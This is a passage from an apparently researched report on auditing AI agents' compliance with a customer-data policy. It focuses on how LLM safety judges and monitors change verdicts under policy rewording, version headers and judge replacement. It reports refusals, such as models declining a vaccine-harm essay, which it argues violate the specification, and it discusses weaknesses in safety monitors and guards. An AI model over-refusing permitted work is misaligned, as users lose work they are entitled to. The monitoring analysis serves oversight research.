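Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the rule's text. In their study summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues write that differences may also come from pretraining data and alignment methods, and that they can't conclude that gaps in the specification are the only cause. In one scenario, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology. They attribute the refusal to a separate classifier that blocks biological risks, so editing the model's specification would probably not have changed the response.

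The strength of the link between disagreement and violations also depends on who judges. The three judges agreed only moderately with one another. If an objection from any one of them counts as a failure, all five models fail in 49.4% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement, compared with 9.7% under a majority vote.

This is a serious objection to treating disagreement as proof of a defect in the text, but it matters less for a behavioral diff, which uses disagreement only to choose cases. A single judge then applies both versions to those cases. A scenario chosen for the wrong reason wastes a few runs but doesn't create a difference between the versions.

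Defects are harder to deal with when the verdicts agree, because the auditor may never select those cases. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this violates the Model Spec's instruction to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. They compare it to an example in the document where the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moral comments. The Model Spec also asks for factual accuracy, which could justify the refusals, but a search for disagreement would not have raised the question. Auditors therefore also need cases from other sources, starting with the edited clauses. For version 4, these cases would involve sending customer data to each of the three new firms.

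Two versions can also get identical verdicts because the judge ignores the policy text. Such a judge would give the same verdicts even if the company reversed the rule. Weng and colleagues check for this by also giving each judge a strict and a lenient policy that should produce different verdicts. If a judge's verdicts don't change between those two policies, its agreement on two other versions is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

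### Rare cases with serious consequences

A fixed set of tests can easily miss rare failures. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of requests that real users might make and that lead a model to violate its specification. An auditor could adapt the method to look for categories on which two versions of a rule differ. Finding one would prove that the versions differ, though they could still differ somewhere if the search found none.

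Suppose the company adds an exception that lets agents send customer data to anyone who presents an emergency court order. If forged orders turn up once in 100,000 actions, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including one. The two versions of the rule would probably match on every tested case, and the auditor could correctly report that they differ on less than 0.1% of actions. At 12,000 actions a year, the company would expect a forged order about once in eight years. That wouldn't visibly affect the trend in violations, but a single forged order could expose the records of every customer.

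## Whether rewording alone changes verdicts

Even if readers agree that versions 1 and 2 of the customer-data rule mean the same thing, the records can be pooled only if the difference in wording doesn't affect judges' verdicts. Weng and colleagues tested this most directly, using the rewrites that their annotators had certified as equivalent.

### One policy in several wordings

The original policy has six criteria. Under it, the judge should return "unsafe" if, for example, an agent helps with illegal activity or shares user data beyond what the user authorized. The cases are logs of agents' actions from two public benchmarks. Weng and colleagues took 300 cases from ASSEBench, where each case has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. They call a case clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ, and they sampled 150 of each. Only about 10%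 of ASSEBench is ambiguous, so their sample is harder than the benchmark and probably harder than a company's ordinary log. They took another 200 cases from R-Judge, which covers 27 risk scenarios.

Four of the judges are small, cheap models that a company might run on every action. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases, and the others judged subsets. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, judged 200 cases to test whether size helps. Each judge judged each of its cases three times under the unchanged policy, to measure how much verdicts vary between identical runs, and once under each of five rewrites.

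Three of the rewrites are the certified ones, which change the sentence structure, substitute synonyms (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not") or move exceptions to the front, as version 2 does. The table shows how many verdicts flipped beyond each judge's repeat-run noise, in percentage points:

| Judge | Usable cases | Noise | Structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
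| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The pooled effect is statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each equivalent rewrite, but it flipped almost as many when nothing changed, which is why the noise control matters. Gemini's figure leaves out replies that the researchers couldn't parse. If every such reply to a reworded policy counted as a flip, Gemini's pooled effect would be 26.6 points.

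In one case, an agent republished a public-health article on a blog, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek passed the action in all three runs under the original policy and also passed it under the passive-voice version. It flagged the action under the version with synonyms and the version with the exception moved. With the exception moved, its explanation cited the rule against sharing private information without authorization, although the article was already public.

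The effect remained when only clear cases were counted, with an excess of 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini, all statistically significant. The judges also flipped on mostly different cases. For any two of the four small judges, less than 20% of the cases that flipped for either one flipped for both, so an auditor can't draw up a single list of wording-sensitive cases to set aside.

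Even a small effect could matter to the company. If version 2 flipped 2% of its verdicts, all from pass to flag, monthly flags would rise from 60 to 80. That increase of 20 is larger than the drop of 12 from the longer approved list.

### Edits that were meant to matter

Weng and colleagues also deliberately changed the policy's meaning. One rewrite weakened the verb, as version 3 does. In a separate test on 200 ASSEBench cases per judge, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same six subjects. The strict policy used phrases such as "no exceptions" and told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy used phrases such as "clearly and significantly" and told the judge to lean toward "safe".

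| Judge | Equivalent rewrites, points beyond noise | Weaker verb, points beyond noise | Strict to lenient, all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0% |

The judges clearly respond to what a policy says. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped several times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, and 515 of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. Weng and colleagues conclude that the four small judges react to meaningful changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength", which is too strong for this switch.

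The conclusion applies much better to the weaker verb, since changing "must not" to "should avoid" had about as much effect as edits that were supposed to have none. An auditor who saw only the number of changed verdicts couldn't tell version 2 of the customer-data rule from version 3. The comparison probably understates the effect of a real weakening, because some rewrites meant to alter the meaning may not have done so. The strict and lenient policies also told the judge what to do when in doubt, which may account for much of their larger effect.

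### Version labels in the judge's prompt

In another test, Weng and colleagues left the rules alone and added record-keeping notes around them, such as "v2.3, reviewed Q4 2025", an evaluator's ID and a timestamp. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped. These percentages include repeat-run noise, so the table sets them beside the noise rates from the main test:

| Judge | Flips | Noise | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Net change in flag rate |
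|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 6.8% | 16 | 5 | +5.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 7 | 0 | +3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9 | 1 | +4.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 1.1% | 3 | 2 | +0.5 points |

Noise could explain how many of DeepSeek's verdicts flipped, but probably not the direction of the flips. Nine of the ten went toward "unsafe", whereas random flips should be more evenly split. The imbalance is statistically significant for every judge except Gemini. Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges take version strings and policy headers as a sign of higher risk.

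A company should therefore store the version label in the audit record and keep it out of the text that the judge reads. An engineer might well add the label to the prompt as a header to make records easier to trace. If the judge then behaved like Claude Haiku in this test, the company's flag rate would rise from 6% to 9.5% even though neither the rule nor the agents had changed. The actual increase would depend on the company's mix of cases.

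A header that never changes might do less harm, since it would affect all records equally once added. Weng and colleagues compared a policy with and without notes. They didn't compare one version number with another or test the version number separately from the timestamp and other notes, so it's unclear whether going from "v2.3" to "v2.4" would flip any verdicts. If the prompt has to contain a header, the company can use the same placeholder under every version. In a behavioral diff, the old and new rules should have identical headers, or the result will mix the effect of the edit with that of the header change.

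### Whether the larger judge also fails

GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, but Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile". The rating comes from their Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4*E* + 0.3*W* + 0.3*U*))

*E* is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. *W* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the wrong direction. *U* is the share of flips labelled unreasonable, meaning those on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. For GPT-5.6-sol, *E* and *W* are both zero, so the whole deduction comes from *U*, which is 0.31. The score is 1 − 5 × 0.093, or about 0.54.

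The share of flips counted as unreasonable isn't corrected for noise. It is a share of all observed flips, including those that would have happened under an unchanged policy. GPT-5.6-sol judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench cases, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If its flips were pure noise, spread evenly over cases and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, would fall on clear cases under equivalent rewrites and so count as unreasonable. The observed share was 31%, so it provides no evidence that rewording affected this judge. The judge did sometimes change its verdict on clear cases, which is a separate problem.

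The noise correction may also subtract too much for noisy judges. On the R-Judge cases, GPT-5.4-mini's excess was −2.9 points (95% interval −5.0 to −0.7). Taken literally, this means its verdicts were more consistent when the policy changed than when it stayed the same. Weng and colleagues attribute this to higher noise on R-Judge, but a correct subtraction should remove noise whatever its size.

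A possible cause is that the researchers use the majority verdict of the three unchanged runs as the judge's baseline. Suppose a judge flags a case 10% of the time under every wording. Two single runs then disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. If the researchers compared each reworded run with the majority and then subtracted the disagreement between single runs, this case would contribute −6 points even though wording had no effect. With 6.3% noise, this bias could lower the result by up to about three points, so GPT-5.6-sol could score −0.8 even if rewording had a real effect of about two points. The sample of 200 cases is also too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

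### Moved exceptions, a second policy and later runs

Moving an exception had the largest effect for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, but it is also the rewrite least clearly equivalent to the original. The rewritten clause on private information first allows sharing once someone has verified the authorization, then calls other sharing a violation. Weng and colleagues concede that this order may make an obligation more prominent. The new clause also turns an exception into an explicit permission, which a judge might apply even where another criterion forbids the action.

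The evidence is weaker without the moved exceptions. Gemini shows a clear effect for both of the other equivalent rewrites, Claude Haiku shows a clear effect only for changed sentence structure, and DeepSeek's results for both are within the margin of error. Weng and colleagues repeated their analysis without the moved exceptions, but they used the unreasonable share, which has the noise problem described above.

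This objection matters less to an auditor than it might seem. Even if a change of emphasis caused the flips, the judge still returned different verdicts after an edit that three careful readers had accepted as harmless. Version 2 is the same kind of edit, so the company would have to check it either way.

The size of the effect also depends on the policy, the cases and the date of the test. Weng and colleagues repeated the main test later, tried 150 longer cases from a third benchmark, ATBench, and wrote a second policy with 750 newly certified rewrites. The pooled excess for equivalent rewrites, in percentage points, was:

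| Judge | Main test | Later repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Rewording affected GPT-5.4-mini the least of the four small judges under the first policy and the most under the second. The effect on Gemini fell by more than half in the later repeat, possibly because the provider had updated the model. Only DeepSeek's effect stayed within a narrow range. A company therefore can't pick a judge from a published score and assume that rewording the company's own policy won't change the verdicts. But wording had some effect in every setting, so the effect isn't limited to one text.

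### Tests on newer judges

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the closest to a replication, using data collected in October 2026. Han and Kim wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in two pairs of forms, with both forms in a pair meaning the same thing. The first pair has an affirmative form and a negated one. In the second pair, one form states a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice"), and the other states the requirement first and then adds an exception. This second pair closely resembles the edit from version 1 to version 2.

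On 144 constructed cases with rules in English, six small judges changed their verdicts between equivalent forms of a rule 2.8% to 10.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms, but changed 2.2% of its verdicts between the condition and exception forms. Han and Kim didn't subtract repeat-run noise from these rates, though five of the six small judges were very consistent when given the same request again. The judges could also answer "not applicable", and a change between "not applicable" and "met" wouldn't alter a count of violations. A Claude model wrote all the criteria, and no person certified that the pairs were equivalent.

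In one of their examples, a Korean rule said that the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku, acting as the judge, correctly noted that the counselor had summarized but still returned "violated". An auditor who read only Haiku's description of the evidence would have found no error.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges with stricter noise control. They reworded the short instruction that tells the judge what to decide, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points more than noise alone did for factual accuracy, 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 4.5 for choosing the better response, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. These instructions are criteria of a sort, but they have no exceptions or obligations, and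 none of the tasks concerned safety.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable, because when agreement between repeat runs is already low, rewording can't lower it much further. They draw no conclusion from any result where agreement between repeat runs is below 90%. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-sol would both meet that threshold in the main experiment by Weng and colleagues, with about 93% and 94% agreement.

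Changing the numbers on a scale can change verdicts even when the description of each level stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that reversing the numbers in this way never improved agreement with the original scores in 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and often reduced it by more than noise would explain. Auditors should therefore test any renumbering of a compliance scale.

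High overall agreement can hide a change in the trend. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two newer open models kept 95% and 96% of their verdicts on random posts as the written policy became more detailed. The revisions added content rather than rewording the policy, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. But 1% to 2% of posts went from flagged to unflagged and stayed that way. A net fall of that size would cut the company's monthly flags from 60 to between 40 and 50.

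GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most of the smaller judges, which suggests that larger models may be less sensitive to a rule's wording. But two models are too few to establish this, and nearly 10% of Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts were missing, mostly because its replies reached the length limit.

### When the reworded text is the case

Two other studies changed the case in *v* = *J*(rule, case) without rewording the rule. They therefore don't settle whether rewording alone changes verdicts, though their results might seem to answer that question in opposite ways.

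Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded the responses that six safety filters had to judge. One filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which made it "unsafe". Across the six filters, at least one paraphrase changed the label for 24% to 83% of responses first scored between 0.25 and 0.75, but for less than 1% of those first scored at 0.75 or more. Because a single changed label among a response's paraphrases is enough to count it, these rates don't measure the chance that any one rewording changes a verdict. Pinneri and Louizos report no repeat runs to measure noise.

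In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded the user's request to an agent while keeping the filter's instructions, the agent's actions and the correct labels the same. They gave 19 filters six English rewordings of 58 requests, covering 1,220 steps by agents, and used a change in whitespace as a placebo. Rewording raised the rate at which general-purpose models flipped their verdicts by at most 1.4 points over the placebo. Some filters built for agents were more sensitive, and ShieldAgent's rate rose by 3.5 points. Translating the requests had more effect than rewording them.

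| Source | What changed | Result for English rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | The safety policy | −0.8 to 7.6 points beyond noise in the main test |
| Han and Kim | One criterion | 2.8% to 10.1% of verdicts for small judges, noise included |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | The instruction to the judge | 3.4 to 18.1 points beyond noise, depending on the task |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | The user's request | At most 1.4 points over placebo for general-purpose models |
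| Pinneri and Louizos | The response to be judged | Below 1% for responses first scored as clearly safe, 24% to 83% for borderline ones |

The small effect in the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger doesn't contradict the larger effect of rewording a policy. In one of their controls, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict with and without the user's request in all 3,660 paired comparisons, so its verdicts on this benchmark didn't depend on the request. Rewording a text that the judge doesn't use should change nothing, but a judge that has to apply a company's rule does depend on the rule.

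For auditors, the lesson from both studies is to store the exact text of each case, because a summary of an old email may get a different verdict from the original even if it keeps the same meaning.

### Stable verdicts from judges that ignore the rule

A judge might also look stable under rewording because it relies on what it learned in training instead of the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges unusual safety definitions, such as ones that did not treat sexual content as unsafe. The judges mostly kept to their usual standards. Alloula and colleagues point out that the main test by Weng and colleagues covered only four judges and one strict-to-lenient change. The two results are compatible if judges readily adjust a familiar threshold but tend not to apply an unfamiliar definition.

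*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more extreme test on health conversations, in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether verdicts stay the same when an edit preserves meaning and whether they change when a small edit alters it. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first measure averaged 0.945 on it and only 0.319 on the second. An auditor needs both scores because a judge whose verdicts hardly depend on the rule could still score high on the first.

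### What would settle the question

A better experiment would give several large judges multiple policies, including long ones, each in many wordings that people had certified as equivalent. It would run every wording equally often on the same cases and compare single runs with single runs, which avoids the possible bias from majority verdicts. It would also include an edit with a known effect, such as removing the payroll processor from the customer-data rule's approved list, after which the judge should flag the weekly payroll transfer. If the equivalent wordings caused no more than a negligible number of extra flips, set in advance, and the known edit changed the right verdicts, records made by those judges could be pooled across wordings with the same meaning.

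The company can answer a narrower question without waiting for that experiment. It can run a behavioral diff of versions 1 and 2 with its own judge and cases to test whether the change in the flag rate stays within its margin. If the change is too large, the company can publish version 2 as its policy and keep giving the judge version 1, as long as reviewers have certified that the two mean the same. Each record would then have to identify both texts, so that nobody later assumes the judge read version 2.

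## Whether a change in results comes from the rule, the judge or the model

A behavioral diff keeps the judge fixed while the rule changes. But a company may revise its policy in the same month that it switches to a newer judge and a newer agent model. If the flag rate then falls from 6.0% to 4.5%, no one can tell from the log alone whether the agents behaved better, the rule became more lenient or the new judge misses more violations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls one part of this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A new judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same, and the reason can't be determined from the scores.

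### Two rules and two judges on the same cases

To separate the rule from the judge, the company can take 1,000 stored cases and have both judges apply both versions of the rule. The agents have already acted in these cases, so their new model can't affect the comparison. Suppose the revision adds several firms to the approved list, and the flag rates are:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
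| Old rule | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| New rule | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The new rule lowers the rate by 2.0 points with the old judge and by 2.5 points with the new one. The new judge raises the rate by 1.0 point under the old rule and by 0.5 points under the new one.

These effects don't add up. Starting from 6.0%, the rule change alone takes off 2.0 points and the judge change alone adds 1.0, which suggests a fall of 1.0 point. The actual fall is 1.5. The difference is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other:

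4.5 − 4.0 − 7.0 + 6.0 = −0.5

An interaction like this could easily arise. Suppose the new judge recognizes scrambled email addresses as customer data and so flags ten sends that the old judge passed. If five of those sends went to firms that the new rule approves, the new judge adds ten flags under the old rule but only five under the new one. For the same reason, the new rule removes 25 of the new judge's flags but only 20 of the old judge's.

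The company therefore can't give a single figure for the effect of the rule without saying which judge applied it. It's better to publish all four rates than to average the two figures. Averaging gives −2.25 points for the rule and +0.75 for the judge, which add up to −1.5, but the rate didn't fall by 2.25 points under either judge.

Small interactions are hard to measure with a noisy judge. If 5% of verdicts flip between repeat runs, noise alone gives the interaction a standard error of about one point over 1,000 cases. The company would need about 16 runs in each cell to reduce this to a quarter of a point. A single run per cell is usually enough to detect a rule effect of two points, because the standard error of that effect is only about 0.7 points.

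As in any behavioral diff, the company should also rerun the old rule with the old judge. If the rerun differs from the logged verdicts by more than noise, something changed that the records don't show.

When judges receive different instructions, comparing their results can make the wrong judge look strictest. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had models judge responses to 400 requests from a safety benchmark, using 12 wordings of the instructions. In one part of the study, each judge received only four of the wordings. GLM-5 called 14.2% of responses harmful, MiniMax M2 8.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.9%. Yet Sonnet was stricter than both other judges when the wordings were the same. In the main part of the study, where Sonnet applied all 12, it averaged about 17% on the four wordings GLM-5 had received and about 12% on MiniMax's four.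 Wording alone moved one model's harmful rate by up to 24.2 points in that part. Zhang acknowledges that the partial design doesn't cleanly separate the judge's effect from the wording's, and suggests giving every judge every wording.

### Three ways a new judge can fail

A new judge may differ from the old one in more than strictness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang kept the rubric fixed and changed only the judge, comparing Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. The models' weights are public, so the researchers could pin each version by its hash, and no provider could alter it during the study.

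Zhang and Yang used 348 machine-learning research proposals as cases and froze them before the judges scored them. They preregistered the work in six stages. Before seeing any of a stage's scores, they fixed that stage's prompts, analysis code and main questions and stored hashes of them. They released all 14,882 judge calls.

They describe a judge's score for a proposal *x* as:

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

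Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and *w* is the weight of each criterion. The constant *b* raises or lowers every total, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new judge can change *b*, *w* or *g*, and each change needs a different remedy:

| Failure | What changes | Sign in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | *b* | Scores move in one direction and keep their order | Calibrate, by converting one judge's scores to the other's scale |
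| Changed order | *w* | Some pairs of cases swap places | Rescore the old cases, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | *g* | Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

All three failures appeared. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

| Change of judge | Shift in the average | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% | Shifted scale |
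| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within the margin of error | 39% | 26% | Changed order |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% | Lost resolution |

These results show that newer judges are not always harsher, contrary to a common assumption, and that an average can hide large changes in scoring. Gemma's average hardly moved, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to every score can't correct shifts in opposite directions. For Qwen, calibration corrected most of the shift in the average, but a linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

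The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals, so the rule for breaking ties decided most of the top 30%. A person reading the judge's explanations might not have noticed, because the judge still wrote specific reasons for each score. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones.

Some of the 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% came from noise in the old judge. When that judge scored the same proposals again, 38% of its top 30% changed. In a separate analysis with repeat passes, changing the version added 14 percentage points of turnover beyond the noise for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

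Mistral is also a real example of an interaction between judge and wording. Zhang and Yang reworded the rubric without changing its meaning and measured how widely each judge spread its scores over 48 proposals:

| | Mistral 3.1 | Mistral 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Reworded | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Rewording slightly narrowed the spread of the old judge's scores but restored some of the spread that the new judge's scores had lost. Anyone who had tested the rewording only on the old judge would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

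The cases were research proposals, not safety cases, so the percentages don't indicate how often a new safety judge would fail. The same Mistral change caused no collapse on 48 code-review cases, which suggests that the type of case matters a lot. Knowing the three kinds of failure should still help safety auditors, although the failures are harder to see in a log of passes and flags. If 94% of actions usually pass, a judge that gives 93% of cases the same verdict looks normal. A company can detect such a judge only by testing it on enough known violations.

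### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a small audit before a new judge scores anything that matters. The old and new judges score a fixed set of cases that includes both sound and flawed ones. For example, 48 cases scored twice by each judge take 192 calls. The company then asks three questions in order:

1. **Has the scoring collapsed?** If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or its averages for sound and flawed cases differ by less than 0.30 SD, the company should not deploy it.
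2. **Has the order changed?** If the two judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's ranking agrees with its own repeat run, the company should rescore the old cases or keep the old judge.
3. **Has only the scale moved?** If more than 10% of cases cross the pass mark, the company should calibrate.

Zhang and Yang finalized these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so their success on the original three changes is weak evidence that they work. They then froze the thresholds and tested them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 proposals, and 12.5% of the verdicts changed, so the audit recommended calibration. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one on the same proposals, and the audit again recommended calibration.

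The small audit correctly identified the direction of the shift for the GPT pair but understated its size. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of verdicts changed. Calibration with the 48 audit cases cut the share of changed verdicts to 19%, which is still too many for a company that relies on individual verdicts.

The trial also applied only the questions about collapse and scale. The GPT pair would narrowly have failed the question about order, because the rankings agreed at 0.85 across versions but at 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version. A company that worked through all three questions would therefore have rescored its old cases instead of calibrating. That would probably have been the better choice, since 19% of verdicts still differed.

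### Five changes of judge in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, also found that newer judges can move in either direction. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The study included five changes from an older model to a newer one:

| Change of judge | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
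| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a company can't predict how an update will change results from how the last one did.

A school that switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year group and the next would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. In a simulation, Sunkavalli removed this false decline by calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores, which left a typical error of about seven points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five score shifts at least 86% of the time. Reliably detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

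Calibration helped less with individual results. Before calibration, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite human scores above a pass mark of 600. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. A calibrated judge could therefore give a company a fairly accurate flag rate and still be wrong about many individual actions.

In the same study, the effect of another rule change also depended on the judge. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges' scores in opposite directions, by up to 0.79 SD one way and 0.41 SD the other. As with the proposals, the exact figures may not apply to safety judgments, but they are a good reason to measure the effect of a rule change with the judge that will apply it.

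### Adding the model under test

The four cells show how the rule and the judge affect a fixed set of old actions. Suppose the company has also given its agents a new model, and the new judge flags 5.2% of the next 1,000 actions under the new rule. The log then shows a fall from 6.0% to 5.2%. But the same judge and rule flagged 4.5% of the old actions, so the rate rose by 0.7 points once both sets of actions faced the same standard:

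5.2 − 6.0 = (4.5 − 6.0) + (5.2 − 4.5) = −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8

The changes in rule and judge account for a fall of 1.5 points, and the change in actions accounts for a rise of 0.7. An apparent improvement may therefore hide worse behavior. The 0.7-point rise may also be due to chance, since the difference between two samples of 1,000 actions has a standard error of about one point.

The agents' tasks may have changed too. If the marketing department started using agents that month, the agents might send customer data more often whatever model they run on. To isolate the model's effect, the company has to give the old and new models the same tasks, tools and instructions, then have the same judge assess both sets of actions under the same rule.

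For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labeled items, called *anchors*, into the stream that the judge scores. A change in the product can't alter the anchors, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge has changed. The monitor raises separate alarms for the stream and the anchors. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the stream alarm within a set number of items, and otherwise to the product.

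The monitor identified an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 test runs. After a change to stricter scoring instructions, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Anchors don't replace the four cells, because Li counts new scoring instructions as a change in the judge. If the company revises its rule, the anchor verdicts may change even though the judge's model is the same. The monitor also attributes the change to the judge when both alarms go off close together, so it can miss a product that got worse at the same time.

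### Auditing the same models a year later

Rerunning an old model requires the provider to keep it available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how often providers fail to do this. In September 2025, Facchini had four commercial models decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and an elite education. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls.

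A year after the first test, Facchini couldn't audit three of the four models again under the same identifier or access route. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. The fourth model, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027.

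GPT-4.1 received exactly the same prompts in both years. A program read the decision and the amount from each reply, so no change of rule or judge could explain a difference. The table gives three of the nine effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
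| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed significantly between the two years (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect remained significant after Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the small number of founder names. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in the elite or French premium. There is no record of which model answered the 2025 calls, so Facchini can't tell whether the change came from how OpenAI served GPT-4.1 or from a different model under the same name.

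In all four pairs, the provider's successor model differed from the original. In three, the successor was tested a year after the original, so the difference could reflect the passage of time as well as the change of model. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day.

Comparing DeepSeek with its successor shows how a narrow measure can mislead. Among funded founders, the extra amount for an elite education fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would report less bias. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

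The broad conclusion held up much better than the numbers. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. Similarly, if a safety audit finds that every model from a provider has some weakness against forged approvals, that finding could still hold after an update, but a specific violation rate needs to be measured again.

### When an audit expires

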